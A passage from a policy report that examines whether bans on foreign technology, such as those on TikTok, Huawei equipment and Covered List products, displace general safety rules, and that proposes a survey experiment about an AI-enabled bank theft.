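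The best evidence on public preferences for general AI rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

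People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. That was about four times the gap on either of the other two features. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was not statistically significant. It was weaker among respondents with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs.

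Most publics lean towards safety rules before any incident. Foreign blame could displace such rules through public opinion only by weakening that preference or making people feel that a ban was enough. It could also displace them without changing public opinion, if politicians pass a ban and ignore the demand for rules. In Battiston and colleagues' study, few of the people who said they would sign a petition did so, which makes this plausible. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't mention foreign developers or offer a ban, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

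### An experiment that would test both claims

No published experiment seems to have varied the developer's nationality in an AI incident and measured support for bans and for general rules separately. Some AI surveys include questions about bans, but on technologies from any developer, foreign or domestic. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced technologies.

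The missing experiment would not be hard to run. American respondents could read a news story about the bank theft, with the same losses and the same number of victims each time. Eight versions would be enough:

| Group | Developer | Did the thief use its model? | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 2 | American | Yes | Ordered the model off the market |
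| 3 | French | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 4 | French | Yes | Banned the model |
| 5 | Chinese | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 6 | Chinese | Yes | Banned the model |
| 7 | French | No | Nothing yet |
| 8 | Chinese | No | Nothing yet |

In groups 7 and 8, the thief would use a stolen password, and the story would mention the developer only as a company that sells AI models in the United States.

Everyone would then rate a rule requiring all developers, including American ones, to test their models for hacking risks before release. Groups 3, 5, 7 and 8 would also rate a ban on the foreign developer's models, with the two questions in random order. Respondents could also choose which bill should go first if the legislature has time for only one, and a real petition would show who cares enough to act. Asking about fines for the bank would also be worthwhile, since breached companies sometimes hope that naming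 a foreign government will make them look blameless, as a lawyer told Channel Dive.

If the restriction claim is right, support for a ban should be higher in group 5 than in group 8, and in group 3 than in group 7. If the gap is large for the Chinese developer and close to zero for the French one, rivalry explains the added support.

For displacement, let G be the share of a group that supports the general rule. The total loss of support when people blame a Chinese developer and the government bans its model is G₁ − G₆, which splits into two parts:

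G₁ − G₆ = (G₁ − G₅) + (G₅ − G₆)

The first part is the effect of blaming a Chinese developer rather than an American one, which Chaudoin and Mangini's result suggests could raise support for the rule rather than lower it. The second part is the effect of the ban itself, which may make people feel that the government has dealt with the problem. Group 2 tests that explanation. If support for the rule falls just as much when the government withdraws an American model, people relax whenever the government acts, and the developer's nationality matters little.

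The sample would need about 1,470 people per group, or almost 12,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 55% would take only about 370 per group. Comparing the effect of the Chinese ban with the effect of the American withdrawal requires roughly twice as many people per group, because it combines the sampling error of four groups instead of two.

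Even a null result from a large study would apply only to the public. If a ban left public support for general rules unchanged, legislators might still drop those rules, for example for fear of slowing down domestic companies. Researchers could show the same stories to legislative staff, who are closer to the decision and may resemble the well-educated professionals whose preference for safety was weaker in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

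## Which legal powers single out foreign technology, and how were they used on TikTok?

A US administration can often exclude a foreign product under existing law. It has much less power to make American AI developers meet a safety standard, because no federal statute gives an agency general authority to set one. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, but mostly case by case and after the harm. An administration that wants to act within weeks of an incident may therefore exclude a foreign product because existing law allows it, whatever the public would prefer.

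### Powers an administration already has

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president, after declaring a national emergency | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source largely abroad | Dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest |
| The 2019 executive order on communications technology, and the Commerce Department's rules under it | The commerce secretary, after consulting other agencies | An undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage | Technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct |
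| Foreign investment review | The president, advised by a committee of agencies | Credible evidence that a foreign owner might harm national security | Foreign purchases of American businesses |
| Purchasing exclusions | The head of the agency that is buying | A supply chain risk that no milder measure would reasonably address | Any supplier to the agency, including through contractors |
| Removal orders | The homeland security secretary, the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence | A supply chain risk | Products already in federal systems |

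The emergency powers act reaches furthest into the private market, but the president may not use it to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news feeds. Congress wrote these exemptions to keep sanctions from blocking books and letters. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers or an open-weight model's files are informational materials too. It isn't settled whether a court would agree, and the argument seems weaker for a model that mainly runs software on a customer's behalf.

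The 2019 order draws on the same act, so it has the same gap. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials review a deal or a type of product, tell the company their provisional view, and let it respond or offer safeguards before they decide. In 2024 the department used this process to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In 2025 it barred certain Chinese and Russian software and parts from new cars, a rule American carmakers must follow when choosing suppliers. The department may be losing its lead role because the Federal Communications Commission now uses its Covered List to restrict whole categories of foreign-made technology (Badgi, 2026, *The FCC Covered List*). In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Peter Jeydel questions what purpose the Commerce office will still have.

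Purchasing exclusions and removal orders are narrower, since private companies can keep using the product. Congress set up the current procedure for them in a 2018 law on supply chain security. Congress also sometimes names a company directly in legislation, as it did with Kaspersky in 2017 and TikTok in 2022.

### A purchasing power used on an American company

The purchasing powers don't require a foreign target. In early 2026 the Trump administration used them against the American company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. No AI incident had prompted the dispute. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

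Hegseth's department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that officials had punished the company for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded the statute.

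A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military tasks (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk of the kind Congress meant (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The two courts may have disagreed partly because the statute in the California case defines the risk as something an "adversary" might do, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person".

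Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). So the difference in how the government treats foreign and domestic developers is partly a matter of habit. Outside government purchasing, the difference is still large. Excluding a model from government purchasing sets no safety standard and leaves the model on sale to everyone else. An administration would probably need a new law to take an American model off the private market.

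### Free speech and due process

A foreign company operating abroad has no rights under the First Amendment, but its American subsidiary and its American users do. They can challenge a ban on a product that people use to speak or to receive information, which could include a chatbot.

Due process gives a company some chance to see and answer the case against it. In 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company the president had ordered to sell its wind farm projects, was entitled to the unclassified evidence behind the order. In 2026 the same court partly reversed the Pentagon's victory over a drone maker the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, because officials had given no public rationale (Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*). These rulings mostly require officials to give reasons, and once they do, judges tend to defer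 to them on how serious a security threat is.

### Why trade law rewards a security label

Members of the World Trade Organization promise each other national treatment, which means a government may not treat an import worse than a similar domestic product. For services, which probably include access to a chatbot, the promise covers only the sectors each country has agreed to open.

Suppose the US government banned the Chinese model involved in the bank theft because it helped hackers, but allowed the sale of an American model that helped them just as much. China could complain that the ban broke the national treatment rule. If American officials defended the ban as a safety measure, they would have to show that it was necessary for a recognised aim, such as protecting health, and did not discriminate arbitrarily. That would be difficult to show while the American model was still on sale.

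The security exception is easier to meet. It allows a country to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case about Russian limits on goods travelling from Ukraine, a WTO panel held that panels can check whether there is an emergency, but beyond that it required little more than good faith and a plausible link between the measure and the country's security. The United States maintains that panels can't review such decisions at all. When panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to a WTO body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings were left without legal force.

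Trade law gives a government that wants to ban only the foreign product a good reason to call the ban a security measure. But it doesn't favour the ban over a general safety rule, because a rule that treated the Chinese and American models alike would comply with national treatment and need no exception. Trade law probably affects how officials describe a ban more than whether they choose one. This complicates any test of securitization, since officials may talk about national security partly on their lawyers' advice.

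### TikTok from the first orders to the sale-or-ban law

US officials alleged that the Chinese government could obtain data on American users of TikTok, the video app that ByteDance then owned, because Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work. They also alleged that China could covertly change which videos the app recommended.

The main fear about TikTok was what the Chinese state might do later, which makes the case an imperfect guide to an AI incident with actual victims. Some of the evidence did concern past events. TikTok's former head of security compliance told Fortune (2024) that employees routinely shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled. ByteDance also confirmed that employees had accessed journalists' data, as Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* recounts.

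In August 2020, President Trump used the emergency powers act to prohibit certain transactions with ByteDance. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the act exempts informational materials and personal communications. TikTok videos are informational materials, and many are also personal communications. Trump also used the law on foreign investment to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. That law applied because ByteDance had built TikTok partly by buying Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app with a business and many users in the United States. The Biden administration paused the litigation over the sale and spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating safeguards with ByteDance, but eventually judged the company's proposal inadequate.

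Congress then banned TikTok from federal government devices in December 2022. In 2024 it moved unusually fast to pass the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, commonly called the sale-or-ban law. The House passed the bill on 13 March, eight days after its introduction, by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate passed a version in April as part of a foreign aid package.

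The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, until 19 January 2025. After that, app stores and hosting companies could not distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless the president found that a sale had ended foreign adversary control. The sale also had to rule out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that companies that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000 per user.

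Congress named only ByteDance and TikTok in the law. For other apps it created a slower process, in which the president has to find a significant threat and give public notice. It did not name WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that Trump had also tried to ban in 2020. This gives the restriction claim some support, since being Chinese was not enough to get an app named. But TikTok was much bigger in America than WeChat, so blame isn't the only possible explanation.

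American competitors also stood to gain. In 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had paid a consulting firm to spread negative stories about TikTok. This is what the interest-group explanation predicts, although it doesn't show that the lobbying changed any votes.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The appeals court upheld it in December 2024 in an opinion by Ginsburg, with a separate concurrence by Srinivasan (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

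The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then asked whether the law targeted speech because of its content. Preventing China from collecting data on 170 million people had nothing to do with what anyone said on the app, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government had to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

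TikTok said that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting it. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get the data. TikTok also proposed milder remedies, such as disclosure or limits on data sharing. The Court held that this test did not require Congress to choose the mildest effective remedy, and noted that a sale would lift the ban.

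TikTok also objected that the law ignored other apps that could collect just as much data, and the justices' answer matters most for the displacement claim. They said that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". In other words, Congress could deal with the foreign company and leave the same practices at American companies alone, at least when it had a good reason to single out the foreign one.

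The Court mostly avoided the argument about covert manipulation, concluding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, approved of the Court's refusal to endorse that argument because what some call "covert content manipulation" can be editorial discretion. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis. A ban on a foreign chatbot would therefore be more vulnerable in court if officials justified it by the chatbot's political answers than by where it sends users' data.

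### Delays and a partial sale

When the ban took effect, TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day, and on his first day back in office President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified progress towards a sale. Trump issued five extensions during 2025, according to a petition summarised by Net Influencer, and the petition alleges that he never made the required certifications.

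App stores and hosting companies still risked enormous fines if a later administration took a different view. The Department of Justice therefore sent Apple a letter stating that the company had broken no law and irrevocably giving up any claims against it. Other technology companies received similar letters. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the department's reasoning would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

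In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American app to a new joint venture. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45% of it. ByteDance limited its own stake to 19.9% because the 2024 law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20% or more. The venture keeps American users' data in Oracle's cloud and is retraining the algorithm on American data.

In *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, Gordon (2026) noted that the deal closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that had supported the law in court, warned that the arrangement could violate the ban on cooperating over the algorithm. Some of TikTok's American staff moved to a separate company that ByteDance still owns (Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance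 retains control of key operations (report)*).

The administration then relaxed the older device ban too. Justice Department lawyers concluded that ByteDance no longer "owned" the app in the relevant sense because it lacked a controlling stake (Office of Legal Counsel, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, 2026). They relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts about security. In August, the White House budget director told agencies that employees could use TikTok on government devices (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

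The deal is still in dispute. Investors in Alphabet and Meta, two of TikTok's competitors, have asked a court to declare the extensions unlawful (CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*). In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyers added a whistleblower and alleged that ByteDance can still take Americans' data. The government responded that the challengers had sued too late and lacked standing (Foretek's *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026). Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in May that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards. TikTok has agreed to answer questions at a House committee event on 15 December 2026, after pulling out of one in August (Kommersant's *The Information*, 2026).

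Restrictions are evidently easier to pass than to enforce. Any count of the policies governments adopt would include the sale-or-ban law as an origin-based restriction, but the executive branch refused to apply it for a year and then accepted something close to the compromise that earlier officials had rejected. One likely reason is that TikTok, unlike most foreign products, had 170 million American users who would have noticed its absence.

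### Did the ban replace wider rules?

Congress considered several broader bills while it was dealing with TikTok.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Most companies that handle personal data | A House committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022; it never got a floor vote |
| Sale-or-ban law | ByteDance, TikTok and other apps under foreign adversary control | Became law in April 2024 |
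| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act | Data brokers, when they sell to adversary countries or companies those countries control | Became law in the same package |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Most companies that handle personal data | Sponsors published a draft in April 2024; a House committee cancelled its vote in June |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Large online platforms used by children | The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, as part of a wider bill; the House never voted on it |

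The 2022 privacy bill had stalled before Congress passed either TikTok law. Its opponents objected mainly that it would override stronger state laws. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, of California, said it protected people less well than her state's law.

The TikTok bill could more plausibly have displaced the 2024 privacy bill, because the same House committee handled both that spring. But the privacy bill failed because of objections to its contents. Republican leaders in the House opposed it, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The TikTok bill also gave some members who voted against it an occasion to argue that Congress should instead protect Americans' data from every company.

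The Senate passed the children's safety bill with 91 votes three months after the TikTok law passed, which suggests senators did not feel they had already dealt with social media. The bill stalled in the House, where leaders worried about free speech. The following year Congress passed one general rule, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

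The data-broker law comes closest to supporting the displacement claim. It binds American brokers but forbids only sales to foreign adversaries and companies they control. A broker can still sell the same file on someone's health or location to a buyer in Ohio. Congress regulated only the foreign part of a general problem, and the House vote was 414 to 0. That could be displacement if a broader limit on brokers would otherwise have passed, but the failure of the privacy bills suggests it would not have.

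States kept suing and regulating American platforms throughout this period. In October 2023, more than 40 attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children. A year later, 14 of them filed similar, coordinated cases against TikTok. In 2024, Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it collected people's facial data without permission. By the end of 2024, 19 states had passed broad privacy laws.

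As far as the record shows, the TikTok law did not take the place of a federal privacy law, because Congress had already been failing to pass one. The ban may still have made that effort less urgent. Legislators or staff saying that the TikTok law had made a general bill less necessary would be evidence of this, but their public objections were about other things. The case does show that acting against one foreign company was much easier than regulating privacy generally. The House passed the TikTok bill in eight days, while years of work did not get a general privacy bill to a vote.

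### India's ban and Europe's general law

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. The information technology ministry cited threats to India's sovereignty and security. It used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block online content from any country on such grounds. In an emergency, the government can block content before hearing from the company. TikTok's popularity didn't prevent the ban, though it had about 200 million users in India. The ban took effect almost immediately, unlike the American law, and the government made it permanent in January 2021.

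The timing of India's ban suggests that it arose from rivalry between states rather than anything the apps had just done. The ban did not prevent India from adopting broader rules. In 2021 it imposed new duties on all large social media platforms, and in 2023 it passed a general data protection law, replacing a bill that the government had introduced before the ban. Critics said these rules gave the government too much power over speech.

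The European Union has mostly treated TikTok like other large platforms. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission applied them to TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and others on the same day in 2023. In 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get data.

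EU privacy law also covered the harm that most worried Congress, access to user data from China. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees TikTok for the EU, fined it €530 million, mainly for failing to protect European users' data from such access. Two years earlier the regulator had used the same law to fine Meta, an American company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2023 the Commission and other EU institutions did restrict TikTok because of its origin, banning it from staff work devices, but the app remained available to everyone else.

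The legal tools each government had probably help explain why Europe and the United States responded differently to TikTok, though Europe may also be less hostile to China. The EU had a general privacy law by 2018 and a platform law by 2022, so regulators could act on TikTok without new legislation. American officials had no general statute to use, and courts said their emergency powers did not cover the case. Europe also has few large social media companies of its own, so its general rules burden almost only foreign companies, and European politicians faced less resistance from domestic platforms than members of Congress did.

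## What happened to telecom rules after Huawei and the Salt Typhoon hacks?

Telecom is a better test than TikTok of whether action against foreign companies displaces domestic rules, because Congress had no federal privacy law to give up when it acted against TikTok. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that every American carrier had to secure its network. It rescinded the ruling ten months later, while adding to its restrictions on foreign equipment.

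### Evidence and fears about Huawei and ZTE

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make equipment for phone and internet networks. In 2012, after a year-long inquiry into both companies, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House intelligence committee published *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012). They concluded that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecom companies maliciously. They wanted the government to keep the two companies' equipment out of its systems and private carriers to buy elsewhere. The public version of their report did not establish that either company had spied on Americans through its products. The main complaint was that the companies had not answered questions about their ties to the Chinese state.

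ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, and in 2019 prosecutors charged Huawei with fraud over its business in Iran and with stealing trade secrets from T-Mobile. None of these cases showed that the companies' equipment had harmed an American network. In 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing former officials, that spies had used a Huawei software update to get into an Australian carrier's network in 2012, but Huawei denied this.

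The best public technical evidence came from Britain, where specialists had been inspecting Huawei's products since 2010. In 2019 the board overseeing the inspections reported serious defects in the company's software engineering, but the British cybersecurity agency did not think the Chinese state had introduced them. In Stone's terms, the inspectors had found carelessness. American officials mostly feared deliberate harm and chose to exclude the companies, as her account would predict.

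Congress and the FCC were slow to restrict Chinese telecom equipment. Congress waited until 2018 to bar federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, or from hiring contractors that used it. In 2019 the FCC stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment. A 2020 law created the Covered List, and in 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment from the companies on it. This keeps that new equipment off the US market, because most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them.

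Removing equipment that carriers had already installed was harder. The largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei, so the work fell to small ones, many of them rural, that had bought its equipment because it was cheap. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to reimburse them. Their approved costs came to almost $5 billion, so the FCC could pay only about 40% of each claim, and many carriers asked for more time. Congress covered the remaining $3 billion only in December 2024. Corrigan (2024) warned a congressional commission that economic and bureaucratic obstacles could also weaken the bans on government purchases.

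### How Salt Typhoon got in

Salt Typhoon is a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. In September 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had broken into American internet providers, and by December the White House had counted at least nine victims, including AT&T and Verizon. According to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025), the hackers took records of whom people called, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They focused on about 150 prominent people, among them Donald Trump and JD Vance. They also got into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

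The Salt Typhoon hackers did not need Huawei equipment. They used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to a draft of the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). An August 2025 advisory from American and allied agencies listed flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said that a single administrator's account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers.

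A foreign state was to blame for the attack, but the products it exploited and the poor security practices were largely American. A ban on Chinese equipment would have done little about either, whereas a rule on patching and passwords might have helped.

### A rule for every carrier

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks. It relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 wiretap law. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that interceptions "within its switching premises" happen only with lawful authority. The commissioners reasoned that a carrier fails in this duty if it lets hackers listen in.

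The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet their legal duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, limiting what each employee can access, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It thought a carrier that left known flaws unpatched would also seem to fall short. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed a rule that would have made a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, write and follow plans for managing cyber risks.

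A foreign attack led to a general safety rule within four months, much as Birkland's work on focusing events would suggest. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, dissented from the rule and became chairman the following week. The new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which ended its inquiry into the attack.

From then on, the FCC's general rules and its restrictions on foreign companies mostly moved in opposite directions.

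| Date | Rules for companies of any origin | Restrictions on foreign companies and products |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FCC rules that carriers must secure their networks | |
| February 2025 | Three industry groups ask the FCC to rescind the ruling | |
| May 2025 | | FCC shuts laboratories under foreign adversaries' control out of equipment testing |
| August 2025 | FCC requires undersea cable operators to plan for cyber risks | |
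| October 2025 | | FCC closes gaps in the Covered List on components and older equipment |
| November 2025 | FCC rescinds the January ruling | |
| December 2025 | | Foreign-made drones join the Covered List |
| March 2026 | | Foreign-made home routers join |
| June 2026 | | FCC moves against imports of older models from listed companies |
| July 2026 | | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots join |

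### Why the majority dropped it

The FCC adopted the final order on 20 November 2025. Carr and Olivia Trusty, the other Republican, voted to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rule. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat, voted against.

The majority's case was partly legal. In the draft Carr had circulated three weeks earlier, the FCC argued that it could enforce CALEA only through rules, and the January ruling was not a rule. It also argued that "switching premises" are only part of a carrier's network, whereas the ruling covered the whole company. Finally, courts have usually taken "interception" to mean catching a message in transit, but precautions such as stronger passwords also protect stored data.

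Gomez (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replied that section 105 does place a duty on carriers and that the FCC has the power to implement it. She argued that if the problem was haste or vagueness, the commission should have asked for public comment and improved the text. She had proposed a bipartisan process to do that, but her colleagues declined.

Her point about process is hard to answer. The lack of a formal rule was a reason to finish the proposed one, but the majority also withdrew the proposal before the public could comment. It said the proposal rested partly on the same mistaken reading of CALEA as the ruling. But the proposal also cited other legal authority, so the legal objections better explain why the majority rescinded the ruling than why it withdrew the proposal.

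The majority's other reason was that carriers were already improving their security voluntarily. They had agreed to patch old equipment faster, review who had access to what, close unnecessary outbound connections and share more information about threats. Carr also said intelligence officials had told him the rules would discourage cooperation. Trusty (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, justified the rescission on security grounds, writing that "cybersecurity is national security."

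Most of the evidence for these improvements came from a letter by the carriers' lobbyists, who said carriers had taken the steps "where practical". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the FCC, had asked AT&T and Verizon in June for documents showing they had dealt with the intrusion, but neither supplied any. She also noticed that the FCC had admitted in its draft that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities. Gomez called the carriers' promises "handshake agreements without teeth" and pointed out that there would be no standard for judging a carrier after the next breach.

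### The Covered List outgrows its origins

Until late 2025, the FCC mostly put named companies on the Covered List. It later shifted to listing whole categories of products. Badgi treated this shift as a matter of economic policy as well as security in her October 2026 assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a product generally counts as foreign-produced unless a company makes it in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The parts test does not apply to ordinary off-the-shelf goods. A router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Vietnam is therefore foreign-produced. The restriction formally applies to allies and rivals alike, but lawyers widely understand it to be aimed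 at China. Companies can apply for exemptions, and the FCC has since granted the first one for a robot, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The official finding behind the router listing cited Salt Typhoon and two other Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon. The listing does not fit these attacks very well. Salt Typhoon mainly targeted carriers' large routers, while the listing covers home routers. Volt Typhoon did hijack small routers, but the Justice Department said most were Cisco and Netgear models that were vulnerable because their makers had stopped issuing security updates. The listing blocks approval of new foreign-made models, but previously approved models can stay on sale and nobody has to replace an old router.

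The FCC has been stricter with companies it has listed by name. In October 2025 it voted to close loopholes in its treatment of their equipment (FCC, 2025). In June 2026 it moved to bar imports of older models that it had approved before listing the maker (FDD, *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks*, 2026). It also plans to extend the list from finished products to all their parts, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*.

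Speed is a large part of the list's appeal. Once a national security agency makes a finding, the FCC has to act on it. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the process "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". The process can also be sloppy. Within two weeks of listing foreign drones, the FCC had to exempt some that the military considered safe, and it later exempted toys. In comments published by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), its president judged the FCC's work on Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022 to be more targeted than the router ban and more likely to survive in court.

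### Did the bans displace the carrier rule?

Unlike in the TikTok case, officials here cited restrictions on foreigners as a reason not to regulate everyone. In the draft order, the majority listed its action against foreign-controlled laboratories and its plans for foreign-controlled devices among the targeted measures that it said made the January approach unnecessary. The FCC (2025) mentioned the laboratory rules again in its press release announcing the rescission. Gomez objected that none of the actions the majority cited would have prevented Salt Typhoon.

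The timing gives less support to the idea that restrictions on foreign equipment displaced the ruling. Carr opposed the ruling on the day the FCC adopted it, before any of the new restrictions existed. The FCC added drones, routers, inverters and robots to the Covered List only after the ruling was gone, so those listings can't have caused its end. At most, the FCC's earlier measures and its plans for more could have done so.

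Party control is a stronger explanation. In December 2023 Carr also dissented when the FCC expanded its rules on reporting data breaches, which bind all carriers and were not specific to China. According to Cantwell, he also opposed a 2024 attempt to stop Chinese companies from providing internet service in the United States, because he thought the FCC lacked the authority. She meant this as evidence that he was weak on China, but it also suggests that he took a narrow view of the commission's powers before he had any bans of his own to cite.

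Some Republicans, including Senator Mike Rounds, backed calls for security standards after the attack. Staff from the free-market R Street Institute also joined EPIC (2025), a privacy group, in defending the January ruling to the FCC. But neither Rounds nor the R Street staff had a vote on the commission.

Lobbying probably mattered too. The three main trade associations for phone, cable and wireless companies petitioned against the ruling within five weeks and kept writing to the FCC until the autumn. When the FCC rescinded the ruling, they welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). Cantwell blamed "heavy lobbying" by the carriers that the hackers had breached.

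Yet industry does not always get its way with this commission. In September 2026 the technology trade association CCIA (2026) urged the FCC to take a more targeted approach to its expanded list. Later that month Carr said the process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). Companies objected to both kinds of measure, and the FCC dropped only the one that was not about foreigners. Different companies objected to each, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the commission's majority had its own preferences.

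Testing the displacement claim also requires a comparison with incidents that have a domestic culprit. In 2021 an American living in Turkey claimed to have stolen the data of tens of millions of T-Mobile customers. The FCC eventually settled with T-Mobile over that breach and some later ones for $31.5 million, half as a fine and half as a commitment to spend on security. It did not require other carriers to do the same. After Salt Typhoon it adopted a general rule, which lasted ten months. Two cases are weak evidence, particularly because Salt Typhoon was much more serious, but blaming China doesn't seem to have made a general rule harder to adopt in the first place.

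The new majority would most likely have overturned the January ruling even without the bans. The restrictions on foreign companies made the decision easier to defend, because Carr could say that the FCC was still acting against China. This effect is weaker than displacement, but it could still matter in a closer vote. One test is how the same commissioners have handled other security rules. If they keep general rules when there is no foreign supplier to restrict but drop them when there is one, the bans are probably doing more than providing an excuse. The undersea cable rule doesn't help much, since the FCC combined planning duties for every operator with measures against foreign adversaries.

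### What the bans left in place

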